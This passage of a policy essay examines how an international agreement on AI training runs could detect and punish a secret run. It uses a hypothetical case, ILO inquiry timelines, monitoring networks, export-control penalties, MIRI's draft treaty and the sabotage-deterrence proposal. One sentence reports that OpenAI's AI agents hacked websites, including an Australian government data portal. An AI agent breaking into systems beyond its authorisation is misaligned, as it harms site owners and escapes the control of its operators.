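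By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the presidents met again that month, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks includes this commitment, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced a result.

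The channel could be useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid and the first country's government needed to explain quickly that this was not an attack. But it falls far short of verification, and some analysts want to keep it that way. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for a modest exchange of technical practice instead of an arms-control deal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

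The two governments also disagree about who should be in charge. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

### A party accused of a secret training run

Suppose 60 states nevertheless join an AI agreement that copies the ILO's rules. Each sends two delegates for its government, one for its AI companies and one for the people who work in them. Members must declare any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations before it begins.

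One member, called the host here, has a declared data center with 32,000 H100 chips, which it says it uses only to answer customers' questions. On 1 June it secretly begins a 90-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations there. In July an engineer leaves the country and tells colleagues abroad about the run. On 1 August a staff delegate from another country files a complaint.

The ILO's Governing Body holds its main sessions in March and November. If the agreement's executive council kept the same calendar, it would not consider the complaint until November unless members called a special session, and the run would have ended on 30 August. Suppose the council acts quickly and appoints a commission at that session, instead of encouraging dialogue as the Governing Body did over Saudi Arabia.

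The host refuses entry and withholds its computer logs. Other members must hand over what they have, so the commission receives chip sales records and infrared images showing that the building was hot all summer. All of this is also consistent with using the building to serve customers. The case therefore depends on the engineer, who might be mistaken or hold a grudge.

The refusal is evidence of a violation, but probably not strong evidence. If the commission thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the run took place, and violators refuse entry three times as often as innocent states, the refusal raises the chance to 56 percent, which is a weak basis for accusing a government. A second, independent witness whose account was three times as likely if the run took place as if it did not would raise the chance further, to 79 percent.

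The commission could confidently report that the host broke its duty to provide information. It might also find reasonable grounds to believe that the run took place if it had two good witnesses or authentic logs.

The commission might recommend that the host declare the run, admit inspectors and delete the model, though nobody could verify the deletion. The host would have three months to answer. If the host rejected the report, the members' conference could ask governments and companies to review their dealings with it. Chip suppliers might stop selling to the host, but it would have the model throughout this process.

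### Three months against thirty-nine

The ILO's second inquiry into Myanmar took about 16 months from its creation to its report, and 39 months to the Article 33 resolution. At the same pace, the commission in the imaginary case would report in March of the third year. A conference that meets every June would adopt its resolution in June of the fifth year, four years after the run began.

| Process | Time taken | Complete 90-day runs in that time |
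|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection, from naming the site to entry | Up to about 5 days under the rules | 0 |
| Snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, from notice to decision | 30 days | 0 |
| Second Myanmar inquiry, from creation to report | 16 months | 5 |
| Nicaragua inquiry, from creation to first meeting | 18 months | 6 |
| Second Myanmar inquiry, from creation to Article 33 | 39 months | 13 |

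Training methods would improve too. If the computing needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, it would fall by a factor of 4 in 16 months and about 29 in 39 months. By the time of the resolution, a model that had taken 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would take about 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The host could have trained much better models by then, and other countries could probably copy the original cheaply.

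Delay does less damage in the ILO's cases because forced labour usually goes on for years, so a late report can still help the people subjected to it. A training run is over in months, and the resulting model is easy to copy. An AI agreement could reduce the damage from delay by also banning the possession and use of a model from a forbidden run. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans keeping chemical weapons as well as making them, which is why the bombs that inspectors found in Syria in 2026 still mattered.

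About 23 of the 39 months passed after the Myanmar commission had reported, while the ILO waited for the authorities to comply and then agreed on a response. Permanent staff, fixed deadlines and penalties chosen in advance could remove much of the delay. But even a fast commission would probably need at least a few months to collect testimony, authenticate it and hear the government's side.

### What would carry over from the ILO

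Letting people outside government file complaints is probably the ILO feature most worth copying. Laboratory staff are likely to know about a secret training run before any foreign government does. Their complaints would also avoid the need for one government to accuse another, which has kept states from ever requesting a chemical challenge inspection.

However, a company could accuse a competitor to delay it or learn its secrets. A small panel could guard against this by checking each complaint in confidence before the council discussed it. The panel could also keep the complainant's name from the host. The host would object, as in the Saudi case, that it can't answer an anonymous witness, but it could still produce its logs.

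Staff would need more protection than a promise from their own government. Su Su Nway went to prison in Myanmar after winning a case about forced labour, and someone who reveals a military AI project would face worse. Members could agree to offer such people residence and an income abroad. That would cost much less than a spy satellite, but it would be expensive by the standards of human-rights work, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at the leading AI companies earn between $500,000 and $3 million a year.

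The public report would carry over too, although the commission would have to keep technical secrets in a confidential annex.

The ILO relies mainly on testimony from victims of forced labour, who are too numerous for a government to silence them all. An inquiry into an AI training run would lack this evidence, because a run has no victims while it is happening. The only witnesses are employees, and the host state can choose them for their loyalty.

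People may suffer harm later, when someone uses the model. In 2026, for example, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The owners of a hacked site have records of the attack, which could help show what a model can do. But these records wouldn't show how much computing the model's training used, and they would come too late to stop it.

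### Inspections that begin automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a permanent inspectorate with a global monitoring network that would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that companies volunteer. An unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection without a complaint, so no state would have to accuse another.

Part of their model is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which has a network of 337 monitoring facilities. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, although North Korea never signed the treaty and the treaty has never entered into force. This is an impressive precedent for monitoring a state without its consent, but it works because an underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries. Most of the evidence of an AI training run stays inside the host's territory,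 where the host can order its electricity companies to stop reporting.

False alarms would be a bigger problem than the proposal suggests. Suppose the network checks 1,000 large data centers every month and wrongly flags 1 percent of them each time, producing 120 false alarms a year. If one real violation occurs each year and the network has an 80 percent chance of catching it, fewer than 1 percent of alarms will be genuine.

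False alarms might not matter if they led only to a short visit by inspectors, and frequent visits to innocent sites would make each visit feel less like an accusation. But false alarms would matter a great deal if governments treated every alarm as grounds for a penalty. Some governments would also find it convenient to dismiss a real alarm as false.

A host that refuses a complaint-based inspection can also refuse one triggered by an alarm. In the imaginary case there might be no alarm, because the site's electricity use looked normal, so the network would need readings from inside the building. If the agreement required these every day, the host would have to falsify them or cut them off to hide the run, and inspectors would notice missing readings within a day. The agreement could count the interruption itself as a violation, so the council could respond while the run was still going.

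### Penalties agreed in advance

Daley starts from a narrower bargain, in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a threshold before it began, but would not limit these runs. Companies would keep records that they could not secretly change. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip counts and ask for access when something didn't match. The two governments would agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

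Daley argues that if inspectors discover a training run only after someone has copied the finished model, the agreement has given its members "information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks during training, a rapid challenge process, and consequences that increase in steps, such as more inspections and the loss of access to each other's markets.

More inspections would be a suitable response to a company that filed its records late. They would do little against a host that refuses all inspectors, since it can refuse the extra ones too. Cutting off market access would affect that host without anyone entering its territory, so it is the more useful response to a refusal.

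However, the United States has already used much of this penalty against China by limiting chip exports. In November 2026 it also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. According to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, the latest rules have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. But Alibaba says it is training its next model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. A threat to cut off China's supply becomes weaker as China makes more of its own chips.

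The United States could instead offer to relax its export controls if China accepted inspection. China might find this less attractive than it sounds. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks.

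Daley also admits that a country might not want even this modest bargain if it thought a lead in AI would become permanent. Trump's remarks in September are consistent with that reasoning. He said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and added, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

### Putting the chips under watch first

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and members would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites.

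The arithmetic supports a limit as low as 16 chips. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 320 H100s for 90 days, so 16 of them would need almost five years.

This design handles refusal better than the others because inspectors would already be watching the chips. To refuse inspection, a host would have to block the cameras or remove the chips, and other members would know within hours. But inspectors would not see any chips the host had hidden beforehand.

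MIRI's draft also lets members act against a state that endangers the agreement, whether or not it has joined, with force as a last resort. A treaty can't give them the right to use force, because the UN Charter's ban would still apply. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks on the training run and, if those fail, bomb the data center. Because each state knows this, none tries to gain such a lead.

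Sabotage doesn't require the target state's consent, so a state could not block it simply by refusing to cooperate. The threat of sabotage could also give a state a reason to admit inspectors and show that it is not making such an attempt. Iraq, for example, let inspectors return in 2002 under a threat of war.

Critics doubt that the deterrence would be stable. Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, warned in 2025 that attacks on another nuclear power's data centers could escalate into war. Jason Ross Arnold argued the same year that states can't observe one another's progress well enough to know when to attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work with imperfect information.

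Arnold's objection seems more convincing. A government planning sabotage has the same evidence as the commission in the imaginary case, but less time to check it and no duty to hear the other side. If the government is wrong, it has attacked a country that was keeping its promise. Sabotage can also end verification, as the 2025 attacks on Iran did for its enriched uranium.

### Staff, money and the right to leave

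A permanent inspectorate would compete with AI companies for staff. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Paying that many people $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than half a percent of the $13 billion cost of a data center for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

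Companies could lend staff more cheaply, but UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows the risk that a borrowed inspector may also be working for someone else. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that the OPCW loses expertise because it limits inspectors to seven years. An AI inspectorate would need to keep good inspectors longer. It would also need to rewrite its procedures far more often, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

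An AI inspectorate would be affordable, but the method of funding it matters. Lack of money delayed the ILO's inquiry into Nicaragua by more than a year, and an AI inspectorate that relied on annual payments from the states it inspects would be just as vulnerable. A fee of 0.1 percent on the cost of new data centers would raise about $30 million for each gigawatt. Chip makers could collect the fee when they sell the chips, so a government under investigation would find it harder to withhold the money, unless the chip makers were its own companies.

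The notice period for withdrawal is equally important. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, about as long as a large training run. Under an AI agreement with the same notice period, a state could give notice on the day it began a run and be free of the agreement when the run finished. The ILO's two-year notice period would leave enough time for a 16-month inquiry that started within eight months of the notice.

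An agreement could also state that an investigation continues after the accused state leaves, as the treaty of the International Criminal Court does. The Philippines left the Court in March 2019, but the Court kept investigating killings committed while the country was a member. This kept the case open until domestic politics changed. Former president Rodrigo Duterte fell out with his successor, whose government arrested him in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague.

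MIRI's draft requires a state to give a year's notice before leaving and, during that year, to help show that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. A state leaving in order to build such AI would be very unlikely to agree to this.

### When the accused is a permanent member

All these designs are easier to imagine working against a middle-sized country than against the United States or China, which have the most computing power and can veto any binding measure by the Security Council. The agreement could let a majority of its members impose penalties, as OPCW members did against Syria. But many members would depend on the United States or China for trade or defence.

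The ILO's record offers little reassurance that this kind of inquiry could police an AI agreement, because none of its commissions of inquiry has investigated a permanent member of the Security Council. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the ILO's two main conventions on trade union rights, so neither can face an Article 26 complaint under them. The United States also left the ILO in 1977 and stayed out for more than two years.

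Great powers have accepted intrusive inspection so that they could watch each other in return. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

That treaty also shows what happens when the parties stop trusting each other. In 2014, after the inspections had ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the two countries argued for five years until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

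Withdrawal or suspension is probably the most serious penalty available against a permanent member. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious breach of a two-party treaty allows the other party to suspend or end it. If China broke an AI agreement, the United States could resume large training runs, and China could do the same if the United States broke it. This threat is believable because each government would want to carry it out. But doing so would restart the race the agreement was supposed to prevent, so each would have some reason to overlook a small violation.

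In such a dispute, an independent finding could help other countries decide whether the accusation was honest or an excuse to leave the agreement, but it could not make either government open a data center. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have the most influence because of their place in the chip supply chain. Their companies already observe restrictions on sales to China, but both countries rely on the United States for their defence and are much less likely to cut it off.
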